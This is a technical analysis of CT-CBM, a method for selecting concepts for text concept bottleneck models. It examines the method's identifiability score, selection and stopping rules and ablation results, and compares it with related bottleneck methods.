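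A builder can look for such swaps by using matched pairs, as in the melanoma audit. The builder would compare articles with and without company names, first among articles that contain financial terms and then among those that don't. The difference would be 0 in both groups. The method needs enough articles in which only one of the two concepts appears. When Rahman and colleagues tried to repeat their pairing with labels from a second concept model, they found only 37 training pairs for one of the four signs, too few to test that sign.

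## From scores to a bottleneck, step by step

CT-CBM builds a bank of candidate concepts from a classifier's training texts, scores each one, and adds concepts in rounds until a model that uses only the concepts performs almost as well as one that also uses the whole embedding. Because the language model stays fixed, each round trains only small layers on top of it.

### Building the candidate bank

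Bhan and colleagues give every text to the language model Gemma-2-9B and ask it to list the main topics in as few words as possible. The prompt contains two solved examples. One is a passage about growing cities, with the topics "urban development", "cultural heritage" and "conflict".

Gemma often gives nearly identical topics different names, so the next step merges these topics. A sentence-embedding model turns each topic into a list of numbers, the UMAP algorithm compresses each list to five numbers, and the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm groups topics that lie close together. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both belong to the cluster "supernatural entities". Gemma names each cluster by summarising what the 15 topics nearest the cluster's centre have in common. The names for AG News include "Financial terms related to money" and "Acronyms and initials". The scoring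 doesn't use these names, so a poor name can mislead a reader but doesn't affect the scores.

Each cluster becomes a candidate concept, and a text has the concept if one of its topics belongs to the cluster. This method needs one request per text. C3M, a rival method for building text bottlenecks, needs one for every pair of text and concept. For the 4,000 training texts of AG News and a bank of 100 concepts, C3M would need 400,000 requests instead of 4,000.

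These labels take less work to produce, but they mark only the concepts that Gemma lists among a text's main topics. An article that mentions share prices in passing is labelled as having no financial terms if Gemma doesn't list them. Most concepts also become rare. If Gemma lists four topics per text, the average concept in a bank of 100 is marked in at most 4% of the texts. And because Gemma samples its answers at random, a second run can produce a different bank. Anyone who already has a labelled list of concepts can skip this step, since the rest of CT-CBM works with any bank.

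### The identifiability score

CT-CBM computes a mean-difference CAV and an importance score, either CIG or TCAV, for each candidate. It then tests how well the CAV detects the concept in a separate set of labelled texts, the development set. The rule marks the concept as present in a text if the projection of the embedding $h(x)$ on the CAV $v$ exceeds the median projection $M$:

$$\hat t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \cdot h(x) > M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

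The identifiability score is the F1 score of these predictions against the concept labels. Lengthening the CAV scales the projections and their median by the same factor, so its length affects CIG but not identifiability.

The choice of the median has a side effect that Bhan and colleagues don't discuss, but that follows from the formula. The rule always marks half of the texts as positive, however rare the concept is. Let $p$ be the share of texts that have the concept, and $r$ the share of those texts whose projection lies above the median. F1 equals twice the share of correctly marked texts, divided by the sum of the share marked and the share that have the concept:

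$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{p + 0.5}$$

If the concept occurs in at most half of the texts, a perfect direction places all the texts containing it above the median, so $r = 1$ and F1 reaches its ceiling of $2p/(p+0.5)$. A direction unrelated to the concept places about half of those texts above the median, so its F1 is about half the ceiling. If the concept occurs in more than half of the texts, even a perfect direction leaves some of the texts containing it below the median.

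| Share of texts with the concept | F1, unrelated direction | F1, perfect direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

For a concept that occurs in at most half of the texts, a better direction can no more than double the score of an unrelated one. Frequency matters far more, since the maximum score rises by a factor of 5.5 as frequency goes from 5% to 50%. A concept that occurs in more than about 11% of texts outscores a perfectly detectable concept that occurs in 5%, even if the more frequent concept's CAV detects nothing.

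This penalizes concepts specific to one class. In a problem with 14 equally common classes, a concept that occurs in every text of one class and nowhere else has a share of about 7%, so its identifiability can be at most 0.25. A vaguer concept that spreads over seven classes could reach 1.

Some preference for common concepts is reasonable, because a rare concept gives the bottleneck few examples to learn from. But a builder could handle this by setting a minimum frequency, and measure detectability separately. One suitable measure is the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher projection onto the concept's direction than a random text without it. However common the concept is, this probability is 0.5 for an unrelated direction and 1 for a direction that separates the two groups perfectly.

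### Multiplying importance by identifiability

A candidate's final score is its importance times its identifiability, so a low value for either one lowers the score. The two values don't have to share a unit, because if CIG were ten times as large for every concept, every final score would also be ten times as large and the ranking would stay the same.

The score that varies more in relative terms has more influence on the ranking. Concept A ranks above concept B if the ratio of A's importance to B's is greater than the ratio of B's identifiability to A's. If CIG varies 50-fold across the concepts but identifiability varies only threefold, CIG largely determines the ranking. Summed TCAV scores are often tied, in which case identifiability determines the order of the tied concepts.

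The next table uses invented values for four concepts in the news example.

| Concept | Share of texts | Identifiability | CIG | Product with CIG | Summed TCAV | Product with TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial terms | 25% | 0.64 | 3.0 | 1.92 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Match results | 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Company names | 40% | 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.28 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Central banks | 5% | 0.18 | 6.0 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.18 |

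Central banks rank last with both scores, although they have twice the CIG of any other concept and their CAV detects them perfectly. Company names rank third with CIG and first with TCAV. They raise the logits of two classes and are the most common concept.

### The starting set

Before training anything, CT-CBM picks a starting set large enough that at least 99% of the training texts contain one of its concepts. It first runs HDBSCAN again, this time grouping concepts that tend to occur in the same texts instead of topics with similar meanings. For example, "central banks" and "exchange rates" might be separate concepts but belong to the same group because the same articles mention both.

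CT-CBM then takes the highest-scoring concept from each group in turn. If the news concepts form a finance group, a sport group and a technology group, the first pass might select "financial terms", "match results" and "consumer devices". If these three concepts cover only 70% of the texts, a second pass takes the next concept from each group, and the passes continue until coverage reaches 99%.

The procedure doesn't guarantee a minimal set, although Bhan and colleagues call the result one. It picks concepts by score, regardless of how many uncovered texts they would cover, so a high-scoring concept can enter the list even if every text that contains it already has another selected concept.

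The coverage rule also favours common concepts. If concepts occurred independently, covering 99% of texts would take 13 concepts that each appear in 30% of texts, or 90 that each appear in 5%. The finished bottlenecks contain only 12 to 20 concepts, and 12 concepts can cover 99% of texts only if they appear in at least 8% of texts on average. Much of the final list may therefore already be in place before the first round of training. Bhan and colleagues don't report the size of the starting sets, which would help show how much the later rounds contribute.

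### Redundant concepts

CT-CBM calculates all scores once, at the start. Suppose "financial terms" and "stock prices" occur in almost the same articles and both score highly. Once "financial terms" is in the list, "stock prices" adds almost nothing, but its score doesn't change, so a ranking by score alone would select both.

Grouping delays this because the two concepts probably share a group, so the procedure can't choose "stock prices" until it has taken a concept from every other group. But if it needs another pass, it may choose "stock prices" next, ahead of lower-scoring concepts in the same group that would add more. Grouping can also delay a useful concept. For example, "company names" and "consumer devices" may often occur together, but only "consumer devices" helps distinguish technology articles from business articles.

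Concepts that never occur together can also be redundant. Suppose a news collection has four equally common classes, and each has a concept that occurs in all of its articles and in no others: "financial terms" for business, "match results" for sport, "consumer devices" for technology and "foreign affairs" for world news. Any three of these concepts determine the class, since an article with none of them must belong to the fourth class. Grouping can't detect this redundancy because the four concepts never appear in the same text. The coverage rule requires the fourth concept because the other three cover only 75% of the texts. Keeping it may suit readers, who would otherwise have to infer world news from the absence of the other three concepts.

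Other methods update the value of each candidate as the list grows. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the observation that the top concepts in a ranking are often strongly correlated. In their example, once "has red breast" is in a list for birds, "has red chest" is nearly worthless, and a concept such as beak shape should come next. They choose the concept $c$ with the highest value of

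$$I(c;\,y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} I(c;\,s)$$

where $y$ is the class, $S$ the set of concepts chosen so far, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the four-class example, each concept carries 0.81 bits of information about the class. Once "financial terms" is in the list, an exact duplicate scores 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, and "match results" scores 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69. But "foreign affairs" also scores 0.69 after the other three are in the list, although it is then completely redundant. The formula compares concepts only in pairs, and no single one of the three determines the fourth.

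*AnyBottle* avoids this problem by measuring what the whole list leaves unexplained. In each round, Stammer and colleagues fit the outputs of the original model as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the chosen concepts and a constant. The matrix $R$ holds the remaining errors, with one row per input and one column per class. If $c_j$ lists the values of candidate $j$ for all inputs, its score is essentially

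$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

Errors from a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with everything already in the fit, so a candidate that is a weighted sum of chosen concepts and a constant scores zero. "Foreign affairs" equals 1 minus the sum of the other three concepts, so it scores zero once those three are chosen. Dividing by the length of $c_j$ also removes the scale effect that makes CIG depend on the length of the CAV. Each round requires a new fit, but this takes little compute for linear models. CT-CBM could use the same method with its own concept labels and the original classifier's logits.

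A product score like CT-CBM's can also account for redundancy. *ReCBM* (2026) multiplies the class prediction's sensitivity to a concept by a measure of how poorly the other concepts can reconstruct that concept. Two exact duplicates would both score low, even though one of them should be kept, so *ReCBM* searches the ranking for a compact set and checks that the set preserves performance on both the concepts and the classes.

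*Concepts from Representations* (2026) requires each new concept to be linearly independent of those already chosen. This excludes exact linear combinations but still allows two concepts with almost the same direction, although the second would add little to the method's main goal of reconstructing the embeddings accurately. The method also doesn't use the classes, so it can choose a concept that accounts for much of the embedding but doesn't affect the decision.

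Bhan and colleagues list relationships between concepts as one of the things they haven't considered. Their co-occurrence groups cover the most common kind of redundancy, and recomputing the scores after adding each concept would cover the rest.

### Training with and without a residual connection

In each round, CT-CBM trains two models with the current list of concepts. The plain model is an ordinary concept bottleneck. The residual model also has a direct linear connection from the embedding to the classes, which can supply information that the concepts lack.

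Let $c(x)$ be the predicted concepts, $t(x)$ the concept labels and $y$ the true class. The matrix $V$ turns concepts into class logits, and the matrix $Q$ is the residual connection. For each text, the residual model minimises

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(c(x),\,t(x)\big) + \ell\big(V c(x) + Q\,h(x),\ y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the correct answers. The first term rewards detecting the concepts and the second rewards predicting the class. Bhan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so an error on the class costs more than an equal error on the concepts. The plain model leaves out $Q\,h(x)$.

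Two penalties on large weights complete the loss:

$$0.01\,\lVert Q \rVert_2^2 \;+\; 0.5\,\big(0.01\,\lVert V \rVert_1 + 0.99\,\lVert V \rVert_2^2\big)$$

Here $\lVert V \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and $\lVert V \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. The penalty on $V$ is an elastic net, which Bhan and colleagues use to make the class layer sparse. Only the sum of absolute weights pushes weights exactly to zero, but it makes up just 1% of the mixture. It shrinks weights more strongly than the squared part does only when they are below about 0.005 in absolute value. These settings should therefore shrink the weights but leave most of them nonzero, so every concept may contribute a little to every class.

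CT-CBM can train the concept detectors before the class layer or jointly with it. The experiments use joint training, which means the detectors can differ from the CAVs that produced the identifiability scores, so those scores only estimate how well the bottleneck will detect each concept. A third option uses the cosine similarity between the embedding and each CAV as the concept's value, and trains only the class layer and the residual connection.

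### When CT-CBM treats the list as complete

After each round, CT-CBM compares the performance of the two models. If the plain model falls short, it adds one more concept from each group and trains both again. It stops when

$$\text{performance of the plain model} \;\ge\; 0.95 \times \text{performance of the residual model}$$

The finished bottleneck has no residual connection, so every decision passes through the concepts. With ten groups, each round can add as many as ten concepts, even if one would have been enough. The procedure never removes concepts, so the final list can be longer than necessary.

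The residual model stands in for the original classifier. If the original head is linear, the residual connection can have the same weights as the head, so apart from the small penalty, the model doesn't need the concepts. It should therefore perform about as well as the original classifier from the first round onwards, whatever concepts it has.

The 95% rule is looser on easy tasks. If the residual model is right 80% of the time, the plain model needs 76%, which raises the error rate from 20% to 24%. If the residual model is right 99% of the time, the plain model needs only 94.05%, which allows almost six times as many errors. A limit on the increase in errors would be stricter for easy tasks.

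Passing the test doesn't prove that the named concepts are enough to make the decision, because the plain model can leak. Joint training encourages leakage, since the class term also adjusts the concept detectors. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely.

Simple algebra suggests how this can happen. If $W$ is the matrix that computes the concept scores and the bottleneck passes these on as raw numbers, the class logits are

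$$V(W h) = (VW)\,h$$

plus constants. Two linear layers in a row amount to one. For four classes, three independent directions are enough to reproduce any linear head, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A bottleneck with 12 concept scores could therefore copy the original classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are called. The concept term in the loss works against this by requiring the scores to match the labels, but it doesn't rule it out. Keeping the language model fixed doesn't help, since its embedding already contains what the original classifier needs.

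Bhan and colleagues say the residual connection reduces leakage by giving other information a separate route to the classes. That makes sense for the residual model, but the plain model has no such route during training, and its performance decides when to stop. Deleting the connection from the trained residual model would avoid this particular incentive for leakage, though the remaining layers might then perform worse because they were trained with it.

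Park mentions two established remedies for leakage: training the concept detectors separately from the class layer, and passing on only yes-or-no concept values. A builder could apply the 95% test to a plain model with yes-or-no values. That would test the concepts themselves more strictly and would probably lead to a longer list.

### The first version of the method

The first version of the paper, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, February 2025), selected concepts more simply. It ranked the candidates either by TCAV summed over classes or by how many texts contained them, and added them in that order. It did not use CIG, grouping, a coverage rule, or an identifiability score to break ties between TCAV sums.

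They justified ranking by frequency with earlier evidence that common concepts are often the easiest to detect. The published version drops that ranking, but the ceiling on the identifiability score has much of the same effect.

The stopping rule measured how heavily the model relied on its residual connection. For class $k$ and text $x$, the importance of the residual was

$$\frac{|Q_k \cdot h(x)|}{|Q_k \cdot h(x)| + \sum_j |V_{kj}|\,|c_j(x)|}$$

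where $Q_k$ is the row of $Q$ for class $k$, and the sum runs over the concepts. Bhan and colleagues averaged this over all texts and classes after each addition. They stopped when the moving average over four rounds no longer fell, then kept the list from the round with the lowest importance and removed the residual connection.

This measure can fall without any improvement in the concepts. It sums the concepts' absolute contributions, so contributions that cancel still count in full. Suppose the residual contributes 2 to a logit and two concepts contribute +3 and −3. The concepts have no combined effect, but the residual's importance is only 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25. A stronger penalty on $Q$ would also lower the measure.

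The rule also didn't require the importance to reach any particular level. If the bank lacked a concept that the classifier needed, the importance could settle at 0.6, and the procedure would still stop and remove the connection, even though the model relied mostly on it. The published rule checks the performance of a model without that connection, so it would reject such a list if the missing information reduced performance by more than 5%. Bhan and colleagues don't specify what happens if the bank runs out of concepts before the model without the connection passes this check.

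## How much the choice of score changes the finished model

CT-CBM can rank its candidate concepts by CIG or by TCAV, and Bhan and colleagues also tried replacing the importance score with random numbers. All three produced bottlenecks of about the same length and accuracy. The finished models differed more in how well they detected their concepts, but only one of those differences was large compared with the variation between random choices.

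### CT-CBM and two other text bottlenecks

Bhan and colleagues tested CT-CBM on five text datasets: AG News, DBpedia (encyclopedia entries), Movie Genre (film synopses), Ledgar (contract provisions) and Medical Abstracts. They started from three classifiers: BERT, the larger DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they also built two other kinds of text bottleneck, C3M and CB-LLM, which keep every candidate concept. C3M extends a human-written list of concepts with suggestions from ChatGPT. CB-LLM takes its concepts from ChatGPT and uses a sentence-embedding model to score each text on each concept.

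The table gives the results for BERT. Each cell after the second column lists accuracy in percent, the average F1 score (out of 100) for detecting the concepts, and the number of concepts. C3M and CT-CBM learned from the same concept labels.

| Data set | BERT's accuracy | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 / 68.8 / 41 | 90.0 / 56.0 / 41 | 90.6 / 74.5 / 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 / 79.5 / 63 | 99.3 / 56.0 / 63 | 99.5 / 92.9 / 18 |
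| Ledgar | 95.6 | 97.0 / 64.7 / 78 | 95.1 / 47.7 / 78 | 96.1 / 80.2 / 13 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 / 53.5 / 57 | 57.9 / 29.2 / 57 | 56.7 / 62.3 / 15 |
| Movie Genre | 91.7 | 91.6 / 68.7 / 68 | 91.4 / 29.8 / 68 | 92.7 / 84.5 / 14 |

CT-CBM classifies about as accurately as the other two methods while using less than a third as many concepts. On Medical Abstracts, all three methods score five or six points below BERT. CT-CBM reaches only 90% of BERT's accuracy there, although it is not supposed to stop until the bottleneck reaches 95% of the performance of a version with access to the whole embedding. Either that version did worse than BERT, or the bottleneck met the 95% threshold on texts other than the test set.

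Bhan and colleagues tried Gemma-2-2B on three of the collections, and the bottlenecks beat the original classifier by 3.9 to 5.4 points. Both use the same frozen embeddings, so the original classifier's head was probably poorly fitted, which makes the gain weak evidence that concepts improve accuracy.

CT-CBM's higher detection scores come mostly from the choice of concepts rather than from better detectors. Its score covers only a dozen or so concepts, which it selected partly because they were easy to detect, while C3M's is an average over the whole bank. CB-LLM is at a further disadvantage because the test converts its numerical concept scores into yes-or-no answers, which it wasn't trained to give.

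The source of the concept labels also makes a large difference. Bhan and colleagues switched from C3M's labels to CT-CBM's own cheaper ones, which also meant using a different bank of 100 concepts. CT-CBM's detection F1 with BERT fell from 74.5 to 52.1 on AG News and from 84.5 to 50.4 on Movie Genre, while accuracy hardly changed. With these labels, C3M detected its concepts slightly better than CT-CBM on AG News, with an F1 of 54.8.

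Correcting up to four concepts per text by hand raises accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on Movie Genre, which removes 13% and 18% of the errors. Most of the remaining mistakes must therefore come from something other than a few wrongly detected concepts.

### The ablation

Bhan and colleagues tested which parts of the selection procedure matter by changing them one at a time, using BERT and C3M's labels. In the random version, only the importance score is random. The procedure still multiplies that score by identifiability, takes concepts from different co-occurrence groups and has to cover 99% of the training texts. The paper reports means and standard deviations over ten runs for this version, but gives no measure of spread for the others.

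| | CIG | TCAV | Random importance | CIG, no grouping | CIG, no identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.5 ± 0.9 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| AG News, detection F1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 ± 4.3 | 83.9 | 72.5 |
| AG News, concepts | 12 | 12 | 13.5 ± 2.1 | 19 | 14 |
| DBpedia, accuracy | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 ± 0.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| DBpedia, detection F1 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 78.6 ± 11.6 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
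| DBpedia, concepts | 18 | 18 | 18.9 ± 1.0 | 26 | 18 |
| Movie Genre, accuracy | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Movie Genre, detection F1 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 71.9 ± 2.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Movie Genre, concepts | 14 | 14 | 14.1 ± 2.0 | 24 | 13 |

Random importance matches CIG and TCAV on accuracy almost everywhere. The only visible gap is on Movie Genre, where CIG is a point ahead.

The stopping rule helps produce this tie, since a bad ranking should lead to a longer list of concepts rather than lower accuracy. But the lists aren't noticeably longer either. On average, random importance needed 1.5 more concepts than CIG on AG News, 0.9 more on DBpedia and 0.1 more on Movie Genre, and each difference is less than one standard deviation.

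### Is detection better than with random importance?

On AG News, TCAV's F1 is 3.8 points below the random mean, which contradicts Bhan and colleagues' conclusion that both scores lead to better concept detection than random selection. The other comparisons depend on how much the results of random selection vary. If a score carried no information about which concepts are detectable, its list would be equivalent to one more random draw. Its difference from the random mean should therefore be compared with the standard deviation of single random runs, not the much smaller uncertainty of their mean.

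By this measure, CIG is 0.1 standard deviations above the random mean on AG News, 1.2 above on DBpedia and 4.5 above on Movie Genre. TCAV is 0.9 below on AG News, 1.2 above on DBpedia and 1.1 above on Movie Genre. The gap on DBpedia is about 14 points, but the random runs vary so much that roughly one in eight would do as well, if they follow a bell curve. CIG and TCAV may also have picked many of the same concepts on DBpedia, in which case their two good results are not independent evidence.

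CIG's result on Movie Genre, however, is unlikely to be luck, even with six comparisons, because a random run would differ from the mean by that much only about once in 500 times. CIG probably did find more detectable concepts in that collection, but it is unclear whether it would do so again with different labels or another classifier.

Even a real difference in F1 can come from which concepts are on the list, because each version in the ablation is tested on its own list. Detection F1, like the identifiability score, tends to be higher for common concepts, and Bhan and colleagues don't report how common the selected concepts are.

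CIG may also give higher scores to concepts that are easy to detect, whether or not they are important, because it rises with the length of the CAV and TCAV doesn't. Widely separated texts and accurate concept labels lengthen a CAV and also make the concept easier to detect. This could explain why CIG is ahead of TCAV by 9.4 points on Movie Genre and 4.4 on AG News, although the gap on DBpedia is only 0.4. Repeating the ablation with CAVs of length one would test this with little extra work.

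The two versions of the CT-CBM paper also give an idea of how much these scores can vary. C3M uses its whole bank, so CT-CBM's way of choosing concepts can't affect it. Yet between the first version and the published one, C3M's detection F1 with BERT fell from 76.2 to 68.8 on AG News and rose from 56.1 to 79.5 on DBpedia, with 41 and 63 concepts both times. Bhan and colleagues don't explain the change, which may reflect new settings as well as chance. The change reversed the outcome on AG News, where CT-CBM with C3M's labels went from six points behind C3M to 5.7 ahead.

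An F1 score also measures agreement with a language model's labels, so it may not show what a detector responds to. In the first version's overview of a trained bottleneck, "internet" is one of the most important words for activating the concept "Financial terms related to money", and that concept counts towards science and technology. A reader who trusts the concept's name would misunderstand the decisions it contributes to.

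### Removing grouping or identifiability

Grouping has the clearest effect in the ablation. Without it, the lists grow from 12 to 19 concepts on AG News, from 18 to 26 on DBpedia and from 14 to 24 on Movie Genre, while accuracy falls slightly. Random importance with grouping gives much shorter lists than CIG without it, so CT-CBM's short lists are due more to choosing concepts across groups of co-occurring concepts than to the importance score.

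Removing it raises detection F1 by 9.4 points on AG News but lowers F1 by 8.3 points on Movie Genre. The longer AG News list may contain more concepts that are common or easy to detect, which is another reason to distrust an average over changing lists.

Leaving out the identifiability score lowers detection F1 by 2.0 points on AG News, 1.5 on DBpedia and 8.1 on Movie Genre. Drops are expected, but the first two are small for a step whose only purpose is to find detectable concepts. CIG tends to rank concepts with long CAVs higher, which may already help select detectable ones. Accuracy rises by 0.6 points on AG News and falls by 1.5 on Movie Genre, so leaving out the score has no consistent effect on accuracy.

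### TCAV against frequency

In the first version, which had neither grouping nor an identifiability score, Bhan and colleagues compared TCAV with adding the most common concepts first. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Data set | Concepts, TCAV | Concepts, frequency | Accuracy, TCAV | Accuracy, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 11 | 19 | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| DBpedia | 10 | 13 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
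| Medical Abstracts | 13 | 14 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| Movie Genre | 11 | 19 | 90.6 | 91.7 |

Detection F1 differed by less than three points in every collection. Bhan and colleagues cited TCAV's shorter lists as a reason to prefer it, and the AG News results support this: TCAV used eight fewer concepts and was two points more accurate. On Movie Genre, TCAV also used eight fewer concepts but was less accurate.

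The numbers 11 and 19 are weaker evidence than they seem. The first version stopped when the model's reliance on its residual connection no longer fell, so a short list means only that this reliance levelled off early. The comparison did not include a random ranking. If the classifier's head is linear, many AG News concepts also tie on summed TCAV. The order within a tie must then come from something else, such as the order in which the program stores the concepts, and a different order might have produced a different list.

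### Concepts taken from the network itself

Ranking matters less if the bank contains only concepts that the network already represents. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) build such a bank with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. They discard features that rarely activate and treat the rest as candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each one after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that don't, then labels up to 1,000 images as having or lacking the named concept. A concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear classifier on top of it predicts the class.

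M-CBM has no importance score, so the penalty on the final classifier's weights determines which concepts count. To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues adjust this penalty until each decision depends on about the same number of concepts. For each image and class, they count the concepts needed to account for 95% of the total absolute contribution to the class's score. With an average of five concepts, M-CBM reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.2% for a bottleneck whose concepts came from a language model and 76.2% for the unrestricted network.

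M-CBM also predicted its concepts better than a rival bottleneck did on CUB, with an average area under the ROC curve of 90% compared with 62%. Guessing would score 50% on this measure and perfect detection 100%. Unlike F1, it doesn't rise just because a concept is common. But each model was again tested on its own concepts, and De Santis and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 may have produced better labels than the object detector that labelled images for the rival.

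UCBM, the method in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), chooses concepts separately for every image. It factorises a network's activations into a fixed set of concept vectors and measures how closely each image's embedding aligns with each vector. One version subtracts a learned offset from each alignment score, keeps the $k$ highest, sets the others to zero, and passes the result to a sparse linear classifier. On ImageNet, this version used 42 of 3,000 concepts per image on average and reached 79.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.8% with all 3,000 concepts and 80.9% with the original network.

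This shortens each explanation but not the vocabulary. Different images activate different concepts, so someone checking the whole model still has to review 3,000 of them, compared with a dozen or two for CT-CBM. Schrodi and colleagues report three runs in which they kept the concepts fixed and retrained only the classifier, and the standard deviation of this version's ImageNet accuracy was only 0.009 points. CT-CBM's random runs may differ so much more because the list of concepts also changes between them.

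### Selection for vision-language models

Some image bottlenecks use CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same embedding space. Any word can then serve as a candidate concept, because its text embedding gives a direction. *Concepts from Representations* presents PCBM-ReD, which finds features with a sparse autoencoder, has language models describe and filter them, and adds to the bottleneck the concepts that best reconstruct the image embeddings. It averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 image collections, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full embedding. Its selection rule also beat random sampling and a clustering method, by the widest margin when the bottleneck was small.

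A rule based on variance gives a similar result. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks*, start with 13,933 nouns and adjectives. They pick the word whose score varies most across the training images, then remove its direction from every image embedding before picking the next. Once "dog" has been picked, for example, "puppy" has little variance left. After picking 1,000 words, they train a classifier with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 for each word, keep the words with the highest weights, and train a final classifier on only those words.

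Across seven datasets, this method averaged 84.3% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for random selection and 87.2% for a linear classifier on the full embedding. Its lead over random selection was 25 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but less than two on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Shang and colleagues recommend more concepts for tasks with more classes, so the CIFAR-100 lists were probably longer. If so, both studies suggest that careful selection helps mainly when the list is short.

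Random selection does much worse here than in CT-CBM's ablation because the two random baselines differ. Shang and colleagues draw from a general vocabulary in which most words have nothing to do with the task. CT-CBM's random version draws from a bank made for the collection, favors detectable concepts and spreads them over groups, so few useless candidates may be left when the importance score is applied.

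### Bottlenecks built from random concepts

Tapli and colleagues trained linear bottlenecks on 100 ImageNet classes with two absurd concept sets, one of random strings of letters and the other of words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85% with both. This is an instance of the linearity problem, which lets such models bypass their concepts.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept detector so that its weights can no longer merge with those of the class layer. In an ablation, this lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the bottleneck to imitate an unrestricted linear classifier brought accuracy back up to 85.6%. They say the non-linear step makes predictions depend on the concepts. It does prevent the weights from merging, but the detector can still pass on class information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

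Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept set before training. For each image, they turn its similarities to the 100 strongest concepts into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and can be at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. With the vision-language model SAIL, relevant concepts scored 3.66 on the ImageNet classes, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. With CLIP, relevant concepts and Roman law terms both scored 4.48. On CUB, the legal terms scored 4.42, which is slightly better than the 4.46 for real bird attributes. They describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent across models, but their CLIP figures don't show it.

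Limiting how many concepts a decision uses is a more useful control. When Schrodi and colleagues lowered this limit, $k$, accuracy with random concepts fell quickly while accuracy with discovered ones stayed high. De Santis and colleagues found that M-CBM did better on CUB with real concept names than with random words when a decision used three to five concepts, but the advantage had almost disappeared at ten or more.

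Even a sparse model can be accurate with meaningless concepts if the concept labels reveal the class. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and labels it as present only in images of those classes, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, this design came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy on CUB while using only one or two concepts per decision. Its accuracy fell sharply once they labelled every concept on images of all classes.

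De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which an untrained, random concept layer recovered the original accuracy when it had about as many outputs as the embedding has numbers. CT-CBM's concept lists are too short for this, since twelve random projections of BERT's 768 numbers would lose most of the information. But its jointly trained detectors could still learn the three directions that are enough for four classes. Equal accuracy with CIG, TCAV and random importance would be expected if the detectors did this, or if many different lists of real concepts were good enough.

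### An experiment that could separate the scores

Shuffling each concept's labels among the training texts would help to tell these two explanations apart. A researcher could then train the bottleneck as before and measure its accuracy on new texts. If AG News accuracy stayed near 90%, the published accuracies would not be evidence about the concepts. A sharp drop would make the joint training less of a worry.

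One could first compare the rankings without the detectors, because CT-CBM already has a yes-or-no label for every concept in every text. A small classifier trained on the true labels of, say, the top eight concepts shows how well those concepts distinguish the classes, without leakage through concept scores. Repeating this for CIG, TCAV, frequency, identifiability alone and random order would show which ranking puts the informative concepts first.

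The number of concepts has to be the same for every ranking, for example 4, 8, 12 and 16, with the stopping rule and the coverage rule switched off. Otherwise the procedure adds concepts to a poor list until its accuracy catches up. Grouping should be either on or off for all rankings. For the full bottleneck, *AnyBottle* by Stammer and colleagues provides a convenient way to measure every length at once. Each training step cuts off the ordered list at a random point and sets the later concepts to zero, which teaches a single model to predict from any number of concepts from the top of the list.

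Comparing detection across lists requires testing every concept in the same way. One could train a separate detector for each concept in the bank, not just the selected ones, using the same method and texts, and measure each detector once by the area under its ROC curve on human-labelled texts. A concept would then have the same detection score in every list that includes it. Any difference between two lists' averages would come from which concepts were selected, not from joint training or how common the concepts are.

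Each ranking also needs repeated runs, with new concept labels as well as new random seeds, because Gemma's sampled answers can change the bank. Roughly $16 s^2/d^2$ runs per ranking give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points when runs vary with standard deviation $s$. If F1 varies as much as it did in the random runs, detecting a three-point difference would take about 33 runs per ranking on AG News, 14 on Movie Genre and 240 on DBpedia. Comparing rankings on the same banks and seeds should reduce these numbers.

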